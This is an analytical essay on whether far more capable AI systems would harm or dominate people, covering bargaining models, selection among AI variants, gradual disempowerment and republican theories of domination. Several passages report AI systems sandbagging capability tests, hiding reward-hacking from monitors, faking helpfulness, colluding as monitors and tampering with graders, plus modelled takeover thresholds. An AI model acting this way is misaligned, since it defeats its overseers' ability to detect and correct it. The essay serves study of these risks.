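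Thompson's last case is an AI with only one chance to deal with people. It will steal any surplus they produce, but they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive. That leaves almost nothing to steal, so the AI has to pay in advance for anything more. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Unlike many slave owners, though, the AI in this case has no way to force people to work. Thompson considers enslavement separately and argues that an AI would still have an interest in keeping its slaves healthy and productive.

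Thompson concludes that people face complete predation only if they can't impose sanctions, they have nowhere to go and the AI is short-sighted. But in his own model, having somewhere to go protects people less than this suggests, because a short-sighted AI with rivals would still take everything once before people left. Avoiding complete predation is also a low standard. People whom the AI taxes lose part of their zinc every year and get nothing for it, so they are below their no-interaction baseline.

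Mohseni and Thompson seem to disagree about whether people can be safe beside a much stronger AI that doesn't care about them, mostly because Thompson's model assumes that people always produce something the AI wants and can't get as well without them. In the numerical example, people stop mining after the AI takes everything, so it gets only 1 a year. If it could run the mines itself and get 6 a year, it would have no reason to settle for 4 in tax. The AI's patience would then no longer protect people, and a patient AI might accept losses in a takeover to secure the extra 2 a year.

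Thompson expects people to remain useful because, as he explains in a footnote, a superintelligence might mine zinc better than people but would have more valuable things to do. This is the comparative advantage argument again, and it fails in the same way if the AI would value the land and energy that support the miners more than their zinc.

He also considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people only through side effects. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, and would be willing to pay more the worse the damage was. But this would work only if they had something the AI wanted, and a self-sufficient AI may want nothing they can offer.

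### Whether law could protect people

The law protects retired people even though they seldom produce anything that younger people depend on and couldn't defend their savings by force. According to Mohseni, the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that what matters most is a law all parties accept, not shared values, and that under such a law people could live on income from what they own.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that they can gain from repeated trade with people. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) defends a similar idea with the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it is about as capable as a person, stealing could get it shut down, which would reduce paperclip production. With legal rights, it could buy and make paperclips openly. Barnett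 adds that an AI without rights is at the mercy of whoever controls it, so it has a strong reason to hide what it wants.

A commenter on Barnett's essay objects that an AI that does well by owning property might do even better by also secretly starting a pandemic, because AI systems don't get sick. The commenter adds that as AI systems became stronger, people would have less to offer them and war would become less risky for them, until the best deal people could get might be a painless death. Barnett replies that people with very different aims mostly live in peace because their societies make crime unrewarding. But he also says that deception would spread if it were reliably rewarded, so his reply offers little reassurance about an AI that could get away with breaking the law. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems because such systems might need nothing from people and have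 nothing to fear from them.

Mohseni argues that relying on law moves the problem to whoever enforces it. If the enforcer is another AI, people need that AI to care about them. In Chakraborty's simulations, regulation keeps people and AI systems on good terms if there is neither too little nor too much of it, but the model takes the regulation as given.

Powerful AI systems might still uphold the law because they need it to deal with one another. People could then benefit from courts whose rulings they had no power to enforce, as pensioners do. But the strong can deny one group the law's protection and keep it for themselves. In 1290, Edward I expelled the Jews from England and took their houses and the debts owed to them, while the courts went on protecting Christians' property. So people's protection would depend on how hard it was for AI systems to agree to exclude them.

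### Horses, mitochondria and bees

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors, cars and lorries could do their work, though horses were no worse at pulling ploughs than before. By common estimates, their feed took up about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland, which farmers could now use to grow food for sale. Smith puts more weight on the cost of stables in cities and the time people spent looking after the animals. Either way, the resources needed to keep a horse had become worth more than its work, so comparative advantage didn't protect horses.

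The fall in horse numbers is good evidence that a relationship based on usefulness can end quickly, but it's weaker evidence of harm. Horses had died out in North America thousands of years before Europeans brought them back, so even 3 million was more than there would have been without people. Many horses did go to slaughter, and owners bred far fewer. Their numbers later recovered because people liked them. More recent estimates range from about 6 to 9 million, though the counts aren't fully comparable, and most of these horses are kept for riding, sport or company.

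Unlike horses, people own the land, make the laws and can foresee that machines might replace them, all of which could help them. But people also have much more to lose. Horses existed in such numbers only because people bred them, whereas billions of people were alive before advanced AI.

Mitochondria show that one party can depend on a weaker one for a very long time. They descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells well over a billion years ago, and they now supply energy to nearly all animals, plants and fungi. Most of their genes have moved into the host cell's nucleus, which, as Mohseni notes, put the host in control. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, acquired another way to do the work it still needed its mitochondrion for, then lost the mitochondrion altogether. This supports the claim that a host stops keeping a partner it no longer needs, but such losses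 may be rare, since almost every other complex cell still has mitochondria or something descended from them. That rarity may not carry over to humans, because companies are deliberately trying to automate human work, while evolution has no goals.

Being useful may protect a species only if someone gets paid for looking after it. Honeybees have so far benefited from being useful. California's almond growers rent around two million hives every year to pollinate their trees, and the number of managed hives worldwide has roughly doubled since 1961. The rusty patched bumblebee pollinates crops too, but nobody earns a living by keeping it, and it has disappeared from most of its former range.

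People's dependence on honeybees protects the overall supply of bees more than any particular colony. American beekeepers often lose 40% or more of their colonies in a year and replace them by splitting the survivors. Some almond growers have planted self-fertile trees, which need fewer hives.

Domestication can greatly increase a species' numbers while giving the stronger party control over how its members live and breed. Chickens are an extreme case. There are more than 20 billion of them, far more than there would be without people, and farmers usually kill those they raise for meat before they are two months old. Mohseni points out that people who hope AI will go on needing us don't have this kind of relationship in mind.

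### What AI still needs from people

As of late 2026, AI systems would not last long without people. People mine the metals, build the chip factories, keep the power stations running and replace broken parts in data centres. Robots can do some of this work but nowhere near all of it, so AI's independence in Mohseni's sense is probably still close to zero.

AI depends less and less on people to write software and do research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models for these ratings. At OpenAI, people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

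AI depends on people in general, but this gives most individuals little leverage. The owner of a data centre can easily replace an electrician who refuses to work there. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, would be much harder to replace.

Mohseni argues that people should use whatever leverage they have to secure binding commitments while they can still stop AI from becoming independent. But they would have to know when to stop it. If people would halt any system found to be highly capable, such a system has a reason to hide its ability in tests, even if it wishes them well. Mohseni shows that when hiding has a small enough downside and highly capable systems are not too common, all such systems will hide their ability, so a low score can't show that a system is safe to continue with. Researchers have already got language models to underperform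 deliberately on such tests.

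## Selection as a source of conflict

Many arguments for conflict rest on the unexplained assumption that the stronger party wants something people have. Selection could produce such an aim without anyone intending it. If people keep making new variants of AI systems, those that take more may become more common because they outlast the rest. Antibiotic resistance spread this way, without anyone designing it, because the bacteria that survived the drugs left more descendants.

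### How far AI systems meet the conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these requires genes, so software can meet them too. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three.

Companies already offer many different models, and customers adapt them to their own needs. But a million running copies of one model are a single variant, so there are fewer variants than copies.

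Hendrycks's argument requires only some resemblance between generations for inheritance. Developers provide it by reusing designs, data and training methods, even when they train a new model from scratch. They also borrow from competitors and sometimes replace a whole design at once. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that this makes the process less Darwinian, because borrowing mixes the lines of descent and natural selection normally works through small changes rather than leaps planned by an engineer. They see Lewontin's conditions as only a minimum, and think a process can meet them while having little else in common with evolution in the wild.

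AI systems most clearly meet the third condition, since some models gain millions of users and others disappear. But we can't infer from this which traits help a model spread. In Hendrycks's own software example, selection gave people better web browsers. Chrome spread because it had features people wanted, such as tabs and pop-up blocking, while Internet Explorer died out even though Microsoft had stopped people from removing it.

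### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks builds his case on two main claims, that natural selection may dominate AI development and that it tends to produce selfishness. In full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, so selection acts on them.
2. Competition between companies and between states is strong enough for selection to override much of what designers intend.
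3. Selection usually favours selfish traits, and the special conditions under which it favours altruism are unlikely to hold between advanced AI and people.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish, and if they are also much more intelligent than people, people may lose control of the future.

Hendrycks relies on the history of the field for the second step. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its successors learned for themselves and played better, but their decisions were harder to explain. Developers accepted this because they wanted performance. The example shows that competition can push out a safety feature, but not that it will push out all of them.

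For the third step, he compares an AI system that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can and can also break the law when that helps, so he expects it to do better on average. He also imagines one system that is easy to switch off and another that a company relies on so much in its daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. The company is more likely to keep the second, whether or not that system has any drive to survive. Both outcomes depend on what the customer wants. A hospital that is liable for what its software does may well pay more for the system that never breaks the law.

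Hendrycks expects less altruistic systems to take over if they win more business, even when some developers are careful and build altruistic ones.

However, he uses "selfish" broadly, to mean behaviour that helps a system spread, often at others' expense. He says that a system which automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also applies the word to a system that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AI. If successful automation is selfish by definition, it's easy to show that successful systems will be selfish, but this doesn't establish that they will lie, resist being switched off or take what people need.

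### Breeding instead of wild selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they think domestication is a better comparison than evolution in the wild. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and can choose the gentle ones. Boudry's talk description in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses the example of dogs, which people have bred to be friendly and obedient. The genes for friendliness are "selfish" in the technical sense that they have spread, but they spread by making dogs pleasant to live with.

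Boudry and Friederich argue that even ruthless market competition need not have the same effect as blind selection. They draw comparisons with aviation and nuclear energy. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer. Crashes frighten passengers away, and regulators can ground a type of aircraft.

One answer is that breeders can select only for what they can see. Hendrycks notes that a system can win customers by appearing useful, and that people who try to reward an AI for telling the truth reward it for saying what they believe to be true. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a version of this problem. In the model, developers restrict the copying of systems they judge unhelpful, but they misjudge one system in ten. Being helpful reduces a system's growth by 10%, and convincingly faking helpfulness reduces it by 15%. The table gives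 each type's growth as a share of what it would be without these losses.

| Penalty for seeming unhelpful | Openly unhelpful | Helpful | Pretending to be helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

With these numbers, helpful systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, openly unhelpful systems grow fastest. Above it, the pretenders do, because developers sometimes penalise a helpful system by mistake but, in this model, never catch a pretender. Better judgement would widen the range, so the result supports careful breeding as much as it counts against relying on breeding.

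Breeders also select for what their customers want, which may be bad for other people. For example, a guard dog that is perfectly loyal to its owner can still be dangerous to the postman.

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could become a grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without such control. Boudry thinks ecosystem scenarios are further off than they suggest.

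If breeding did stop, its results might not last. In one of Lo and Zhao's calculations, helping people reduces growth by 5% per cycle of training and release, and people no longer favour the systems that help them. After 50 cycles, which they treat as about one human generation, the ratio of always-helpful systems to purely self-serving ones has fallen to about 8% of its starting value.

### When misaligned variants can take over

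Mohseni works out how much policing would protect an aligned population. In his model, variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned variants leave people 10% of their resources and misaligned ones leave them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant 40% of the time and then take half its resources. The misaligned variant loses 20% on average and keeps 80%, while an aligned variant keeps 90%, so a few misaligned variants in an aligned population will die out.

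This changes if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, because misaligned monitors don't report other misaligned systems. Detection then becomes less likely as misaligned variants spread.

| Misaligned share | Chance of detection | Misaligned variant keeps | Aligned variant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 40% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 28% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
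| 70% | 12% | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Misaligned variants decline when they make up less than half of the population and take over when they make up more, under the same rules and penalty. Such a population could look stable for years and then collapse after a single bad update that affected most of its members.

Independent monitors would remove this tipping point, but they would still have to catch more than 20% of misaligned variants. If more capable systems hid better and detection fell to 15%, the expected loss would be only 0.075, and a single misaligned variant could start a takeover. The required detection rate depends on how much the aligned variants give away. If people could live well on a share of 0.01, monitors would need to catch only a little over 2%.

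One unusually caring AI wouldn't solve the problem, though Cappelen and colleagues have suggested it might. Mohseni shows that when several AI systems all care about people to some extent, each would rather another system gave people resources. The most caring system gives first, so it keeps less and grows more slowly than the others. If any system with resources cares too little, people eventually get no more than the share that would leave them as well off as they were before AI.

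The most questionable assumption is that variants spread in proportion to what they keep. Today, people decide which models to run, and they would soon stop using a model that gave them nothing. Mohseni allows for this by counting it as a sanction when a model loses customers or its developer retires it. Domestication is then a case in which the expected sanction is large, so Mohseni can agree with Boudry and Friederich on the mathematics. They may still disagree about whether sanctions will remain large enough once AI systems are much harder to check.

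### Helping people as insurance

Selection can also favour helping people, even when helping slows a system's growth. Lo and Zhao note that copies of one model share the same software and often the same data centres, so one fault can stop them all. If people then restart only the systems that have helped them, being helpful makes a system more likely to survive such a fault.

Suppose a family of models doubles in number every cycle, but being helpful reduces a copy's growth from 2-fold to 1.8-fold. In one cycle out of twenty, a failure stops every copy, and people then restore all the helpful copies and no others. A family that never helps dies out at the first failure. A family in which every copy helps grows 1.8-fold in a normal cycle and loses nothing in a failure. If only half the copies help, the family grows 1.9-fold in a normal cycle and halves in a failure. Over 20 cycles with one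 failure, the half-helpful family ends up about 40% larger than the fully helpful one.

Half is the best mix here because the chance of a failure, 0.05, is half the cost of helping, 0.10. More generally, the helpful share that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*) / (2*s* − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. Here *p* is the chance of a failure and *c* is the cost of helping. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help. The last quantity, *a*, is the AI's ability to restore itself as a fraction of people's ability to restore it.

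With a failure rate of 2% and a cost of 10%, selection favours a helpful share of 20% if targeting is perfect and the AI can't restore itself. The share falls to zero if people target correctly less than about 86% of the time, because they restore too many unhelpful copies. Even with perfect targeting, it also falls to zero once the AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. Dependence on people therefore makes a system helpful only if those people can tell which copies helped them and act on it.

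General gratitude wouldn't work either. If AI makes people richer and they spend the money on all AI systems equally, the unhelpful ones get the same benefit without giving anything up.

Lo and Zhao describe several ways this protection could disappear. An AI family might gain more from building its own repair capacity than from helping people. AI systems might so outnumber human repair crews that the crews could restore only a few of them. And people might stop checking which systems are helpful, since checking takes effort and everyone benefits when somebody else does it.

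People can also reward help in normal times. If they choose the right systems to reward 90% of the time, a reward worth 12.5% of a system's normal growth makes up for the 10% it loses by helping, and selection then favours systems that always help. This is close to what Boudry and Friederich hope a market will do, and in the model it works even if the AI can repair itself. But a reward of that size is harder to provide if AI systems can get far more resources on their own than people can offer.

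### Some alignment may not be enough

A population of AI systems may keep helping people and still do them more harm than good. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful activity increases human population growth and self-serving activity reduces it, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. If AI's influence has no limit and the two kinds of activity are equally powerful, more than half of all activity must be helpful for people to survive. If helpful activity is twice as powerful, more than a third must be. In the example with a 2% failure rate, selection never favours a helpful share above a fifth.

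The model predicts that the human population will eventually fall to zero if AI can also outgrow it without human help. If AI can't restore itself at all, people don't die out, because a shrinking population can repair fewer systems and the next failures reduce the amount of AI.

Between these cases, luck can decide the outcome. More people can repair more AI systems, which makes helping people more worthwhile. An early run of failures can therefore give people time to grow in number before AI becomes too abundant. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of failures. In 52% of them, people grew in number soon enough, within ten generations.

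That percentage is not a forecast. Lo and Zhao say the important quantities are hard to estimate, and their model leaves out most of what companies and governments might do. It also measures human success by numbers alone.

### Gradual disempowerment

Selection acts on companies and states as well as on AI systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it. As Mohseni summarises their argument, states, economies and cultures have served people partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and automation would end this reliance.

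A company that replaces its staff with AI can cut its prices, and a competitor that keeps its staff may go bankrupt. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to worry about its voters' incomes. If it also has automated police, it doesn't need officers willing to follow its orders. Each decision may make sense for whoever makes it, and companies and governments that refuse may lose ground to those that don't.

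Oil-rich states are a partial comparison, because they can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens that helped create them, though Norway still depends on its people's labor.

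Critics ask why well-aligned AI systems would let this happen. If every minister and manager had a loyal adviser with excellent foresight, these advisers would presumably warn them where things were heading. The advisers could also help draft and monitor an agreement to stop it.

But a manager can believe the warning and still replace her staff, because holding back alone would ruin her company and change nothing else. An agreement to hold back could solve this, and good advisers would make one easier to reach. But some people would gain from replacing staff, and their advisers would be just as loyal to them. So the objection is much stronger if AI systems are aligned with people in general than if each is aligned with its owner.

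Another objection is that people who lost their jobs wouldn't lose their power, because people would still own the companies and have the vote. This is less reassuring for the many people who own almost nothing. Voters could tax the companies and share out the money, but they would have to do so while their votes still mattered.

People can also lose influence without being harmed. They fall below their no-interaction baseline only if something else goes wrong, as in Smith's exception about land and energy, and governments no longer have a reason to step in.

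### What training and the market have spread so far

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and praise their bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days and said that a new training signal based on users' ratings had contributed to the problem. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users who had grown attached to the old model protested, and the company quickly brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

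The story supports both sides. Much as Hendrycks would expect, training on approval produced flattery nobody had asked for, and users' affection kept a model in service for another six months without the model needing to want to survive. But OpenAI removed the worst version almost at once and eventually removed the rest, so it still controlled which models stayed in use.

Training can also teach a system to hide a trait instead of losing it. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained a model that cheated on programming tasks and often revealed this in its written reasoning. When they penalised it strongly enough for reasoning about cheating, it went on cheating without mentioning it. This is the pretender from Lo and Zhao's table, but it arose from training one model rather than from competition between several. Lo and Zhao also point out that agents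 in the Hugging Face incident tried to fool their grader or tamper with it.

There is fair evidence that optimising for a score can produce flattery, cheating and concealment. These cases don't show how common such traits are across the industry, or whether systems that have them gain customers in the long run. They also don't show that the market rewards systems for taking resources from people, which is an assumption of Mohseni's model. Customers who notice that a system cheats them have good reasons to avoid it.

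### Whether selection replaces conflicting objectives

Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke then matures in that animal's liver. It has no plan, no ill will and no more intelligence than the ant. Selection can therefore make one party harmful to another without objectives or a capability gap. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly warn, according to Quillette, that AI systems able to evolve might be dangerous long before they reached human-level intelligence.

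In this sense, selection can make a stronger party a threat even if it has no objectives, but only if there is a conflict of some kind. The fluke spreads by getting the ant killed, whereas many gut bacteria spread while helping a person digest food. Both evolved by natural selection, so we can't infer from selection alone which kind of relationship to expect. We also need to know whether a variant spreads more by taking from its partner or by helping it.

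If AI systems have goals, selection might bring those goals into conflict with ours, as might instrumental convergence and badly specified objectives. Selection could equally keep their goals compatible with ours, if people control which systems get copied and can recognise real help. A wider capability gap may weaken both of these safeguards, because more capable systems may be better at faking helpfulness and may eventually be able to copy and repair themselves without us.

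## Being at the mercy of a stronger party

People may object to a far more capable party even if it takes nothing from them, makes no mistakes that harm them and wishes them well, because it could ruin them whenever it liked and they couldn't stop it. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, regard this vulnerability as a serious loss even if the stronger party never acts.

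### The kindly master

The usual example in republican theory is a slave with a kind master. The law allows the master to whip him, but she never does, and he spends his days as he likes. If freedom only means that nobody interferes, he is largely free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that, on that definition, a slave who learned to read his master's moods and so kept out of trouble would, strangely, become freer just by getting better at pleasing her.

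In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit imagines someone who finds every door open but has to pass a doorkeeper who can shut any of them. She can go wherever she likes, but only because the doorkeeper lets her. A slave likewise needs his master's permission for everything he does, even if the master always gives it.

*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this theory to AI, adds that a slave will probably adjust his behaviour to suit his master because he expects her to interfere if he doesn't. She then controls him without doing anything. But the complaint applies even if he doesn't change his behaviour. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that people who learn only afterwards that somebody had this power over them were still not fully free at the time.

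Whether domination is also a harm depends on what counts as part of a person's well-being. If independence counts, as the ability to correct AI does in Mohseni's model, a master's mere presence can leave a slave below his no-interaction baseline. If only things like health, income and leisure count, a kind master may not harm him. Republicans can say that the slave has a complaint either way.

### What domination requires

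Pettit gave three conditions in his 1997 book *Republicanism*, which Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes. One party dominates another to the extent that

- it has the capacity to interfere,
- it can do so on an arbitrary basis, and
- the interference would affect choices that the other party is in a position to make.

Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it and deceiving someone about it. "Arbitrary" here means unchecked. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If he refuses to return it sooner, he interferes with her choice, but on her terms, so he doesn't dominate her.

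The check has to come from outside the powerful party because someone who believes interference is wrong may still interfere out of weakness or malice, as Pettit says in a passage quoted in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017). The check need not be perfect. Pettit thinks people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them, at least in important matters such as speech, work and where to live.

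A capability gap doesn't meet these conditions by itself. A brilliant prisoner can't interfere with his guards while he is locked in his cell. Central bankers can interfere with everyone's finances and understand them far better than most legislators do, but legislators can change the bank's mandate. A party can also have this kind of power without being more capable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes warehouses where software sets workloads and can cut workers' hours or dismiss them, usually with no way for them to contest its decisions. The workers are better than this software at nearly everything else. Strict republicans would say that the company dominates the workers through the software, because they hold that only an agent with beliefs and desires can dominate.

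A wide enough capability gap might still defeat the checks. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers a superintelligent system with a role in government. Republican theorists usually respond to domination by proposing institutional reforms, but the paper argues that this remedy "loses its target" when the capability gap itself is the source. People could keep a legal right to override the system but be unable to use it. This is a plausible route from capability to domination, but it starts with people giving the system a place in government, which they could refuse to do.

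The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke adds a condition. She imagines a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. The robber briefly has unchecked power over his victim, but Gädeke doubts that this is domination, because their society's law and customs still treat the robber as property. If she is right, even overwhelming strength isn't domination unless a society's institutions or norms also give the stronger party a higher standing.

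### Whether only the probability matters

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think republicans have mistaken a risk of interference for a separate kind of unfreedom. A typical slave can speak his mind, and he can avoid a flogging, but he probably can't do both. He is less free than other people because his master would probably interfere with some combinations of choices. Kramer contrasts the slave with the neighbours of a gentle giant. The giant is so much stronger, faster and more intelligent than they are that he could easily rule them, but he hates the idea and prefers to live alone in the hills. Kramer sees no reason to call the neighbours less free, since the giant is almost certain to leave them alone.

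Suppose a kind master has a 1% chance of turning on her slave this year and would certainly succeed if she did. A spiteful colleague has a 20% chance of trying to hurt you, but because of the law, he would have only a 5% chance of succeeding. Multiplying the chance of an attempt by the chance of success gives a 1% chance of interference in both cases. Carter and Kramer look at this product, much as Singer did with threats between states. Pettit cares mainly about the chance of success if the other party turns hostile, which is 100% for the master and 5% for the colleague.

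Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that this ignores probability. They want protection that would make interference as unlikely as possible if any powerful party turned hostile, however unlikely that turn is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies instead that the two views recommend different remedies. Someone who only wants less interference could try to improve the master's character, while a republican would try to reduce the master's power over others.

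Carter and Kramer's measure is the right one for predicting how often people will get hurt. Pettit's is more useful when nobody can estimate what the stronger party wants, or when its wishes may change. But the giant remains a problem for Pettit, because the giant's neighbours could escape domination only by restraining a harmless man, which seems worse than living near him.

### Whether anyone can escape domination

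Simpson argues that if the kind master dominates her slave, then everybody is dominated. Suppose any two of three people could overpower a man, but none could do it alone. One of the three wants to attack him, and the other two refuse out of kindness. Simpson thinks those two plainly dominate him, because the attack would go ahead if either changed her mind. Now suppose the third is kind as well. The man is safer, but he still depends on their goodwill, and Pettit doesn't accept goodwill as a check. Anyone living among other people is in the same position, because enough of them could always join forces.

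Pettit can't solve this problem by appealing to the law, because the state that enforces the law could itself dominate people. He therefore relies on citizens being able to resist the state together. But citizens who can resist a government together can also overpower any one person. Simpson concludes that freedom depends partly on other people's virtue.

Lovett and Pettit reply that a group that might form has no power yet. Pettit gives the example of a café full of hostile racists. They dominate a customer they despise if each knows that the others would back him in driving her out. If they would all gladly join in but don't know this about one another, she is only at risk of domination. He distinguishes an existing agent's ability to interfere from the possibility that such an agent will appear.

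The distinction is sound, but it makes people's freedom depend on what their neighbours happen to know about one another, which could change quickly. It would be even less reassuring with AI systems that can coordinate without permission, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

### Inferiority instead of freedom

Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that republicans misidentify what is wrong with slavery. He thinks people object mainly to ranking below another person in a social hierarchy, a complaint he doesn't tie closely to freedom. As Pettit explains the theory, inequality of power makes someone an inferior only if it shows in how the two parties act or feel, for example if the stronger one uses her power or welcomes having it, or if the weaker one submits to it. The inequality is also less objectionable if it is brief, limited or easy to escape.

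Kolodny complains that republicans worry about what happens in merely possible worlds. Pettit answers that a master's power is a fact about the actual world, whether or not she uses it. He also thinks slaves had more reason to object to that power than to the low rank that came with it, though he accepts that both complaints are reasonable.

Kolodny holds that only natural persons can stand above or below one another, so he thinks it is a mistake to call a citizen the state's inferior. An AI system presumably couldn't make anyone its inferior either, but the people who controlled it could make others their inferiors.

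### What the strong owe the weak

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thinks our humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could have no property. For Hume, rules of justice exist because they are useful to people who need one another's restraint. The strong would gain nothing by following these rules toward creatures who could not resist or retaliate.

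He thought this was our actual relation to animals. He added that their superiority over Native Americans had tempted Europeans to imagine themselves in the same position, and to abandon both justice and humanity. The word "tempted" suggests he thought the Europeans were wrong.

Hume's argument, like Fearon's bargaining model, explains why self-interest may not lead the strong to respect the weak, but it doesn't show that the weak have no moral claim to respect. Robert Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that vulnerability creates duties, which grow stronger the more one party's choices affect the other. A lifeguard has a stronger duty to a drowning swimmer than a passer-by who can't swim does, because the swimmer depends more on what the lifeguard does. On this view, a wider capability gap can increase what the stronger party owes.

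But a duty protects nobody if the party that has it doesn't care. Goodin himself wants societies to prevent some kinds of dependence, especially where one party has discretion over something that another needs and can't get elsewhere. This brings him close to Pettit, although he also doubts that non-domination differs from secure non-interference.

Annette Baier thought philosophers paid too much attention to agreements between equals. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she describes trust as accepting that another party could hurt you while not expecting it to. Infants trust their parents in this way long before they could bargain with them. She judges whether trust is sound by asking if it would survive each party knowing what the other was relying on. A baby's trust in its mother passes because she doesn't love it less for knowing that it relies on her love. But if people trust an AI system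 only because it can't tell a test from real life, their trust fails Baier's test, because the system might behave differently once it learned what they were relying on.

People can have good reason to trust someone who dominates them. Pettit accepts that even loving parents would dominate their children if no law or custom restrained them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to critics that a relationship can be valuable as a whole and still improve when the stronger party has less unchecked power, as the relationship between parents and children did when children gained legal rights.

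### Whether a benevolent AI would dominate

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that computers might one day take control, and that if we were lucky, they might "decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow thinks this outcome would still be a disaster, because even a kind owner's pet can run and play only when its owner allows it. People would have reason to keep pleasing the AI in case it turned against them, and they would find it harder to make plans.

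An AI might instead ask people what they want and do as they say. Sparrow answers that power is compatible with freedom only if those subject to it can enforce their objections, as citizens can by overthrowing a government. If an AI could defeat any attempt to restrain it, people would be safe only because it didn't want to hurt them. Designers might preserve human freedom by making the AI permanently incapable of wanting to hurt people, but he doubts that they could do this with a superintelligence. Doing so might also be dangerous, because the AI's fixed idea of our interests could come to differ from our own. He concludes that the risk of creating a superintelligence is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to one.

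Following the literature on superintelligence, he assumes that such a system could overcome human attempts to limit its power. His argument applies only under that assumption, because a very capable AI that people could still switch off or overrule would not dominate them.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that the same reasoning would require us to hope that God doesn't exist. A perfectly good God would also have unchecked power over us, and nobody could take it away. Luck thinks that anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject one of Sparrow's premises. But not everyone would welcome one. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he didn't want there to be a God.

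Luck's other argument doesn't depend on religion. He imagines a future in which people corrupted by luxury decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. An AI that can't act against human interests lets them do it, while one that can stops them. Luck thinks the future with the second AI is better, even though that AI dominates humanity. He infers that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to stop us for the right reasons. He compares this with an argument by Anca Gheaus, who holds that parents should dominate their children as little as possible, but that removing all of parents' unchecked power would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

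This shows that freedom from domination isn't the only thing that matters, which Pettit could accept, but not that the second AI leaves people free. It also depends on the AI being right about when to step in, and nobody could correct the AI if it were wrong. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

### If AI stays obedient

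An obedient AI system wouldn't dominate the person who gives it orders, because she could always overrule it. But she might use it to dominate everyone else. She wouldn't need to be more intelligent than they are, since her power would come from controlling the system.

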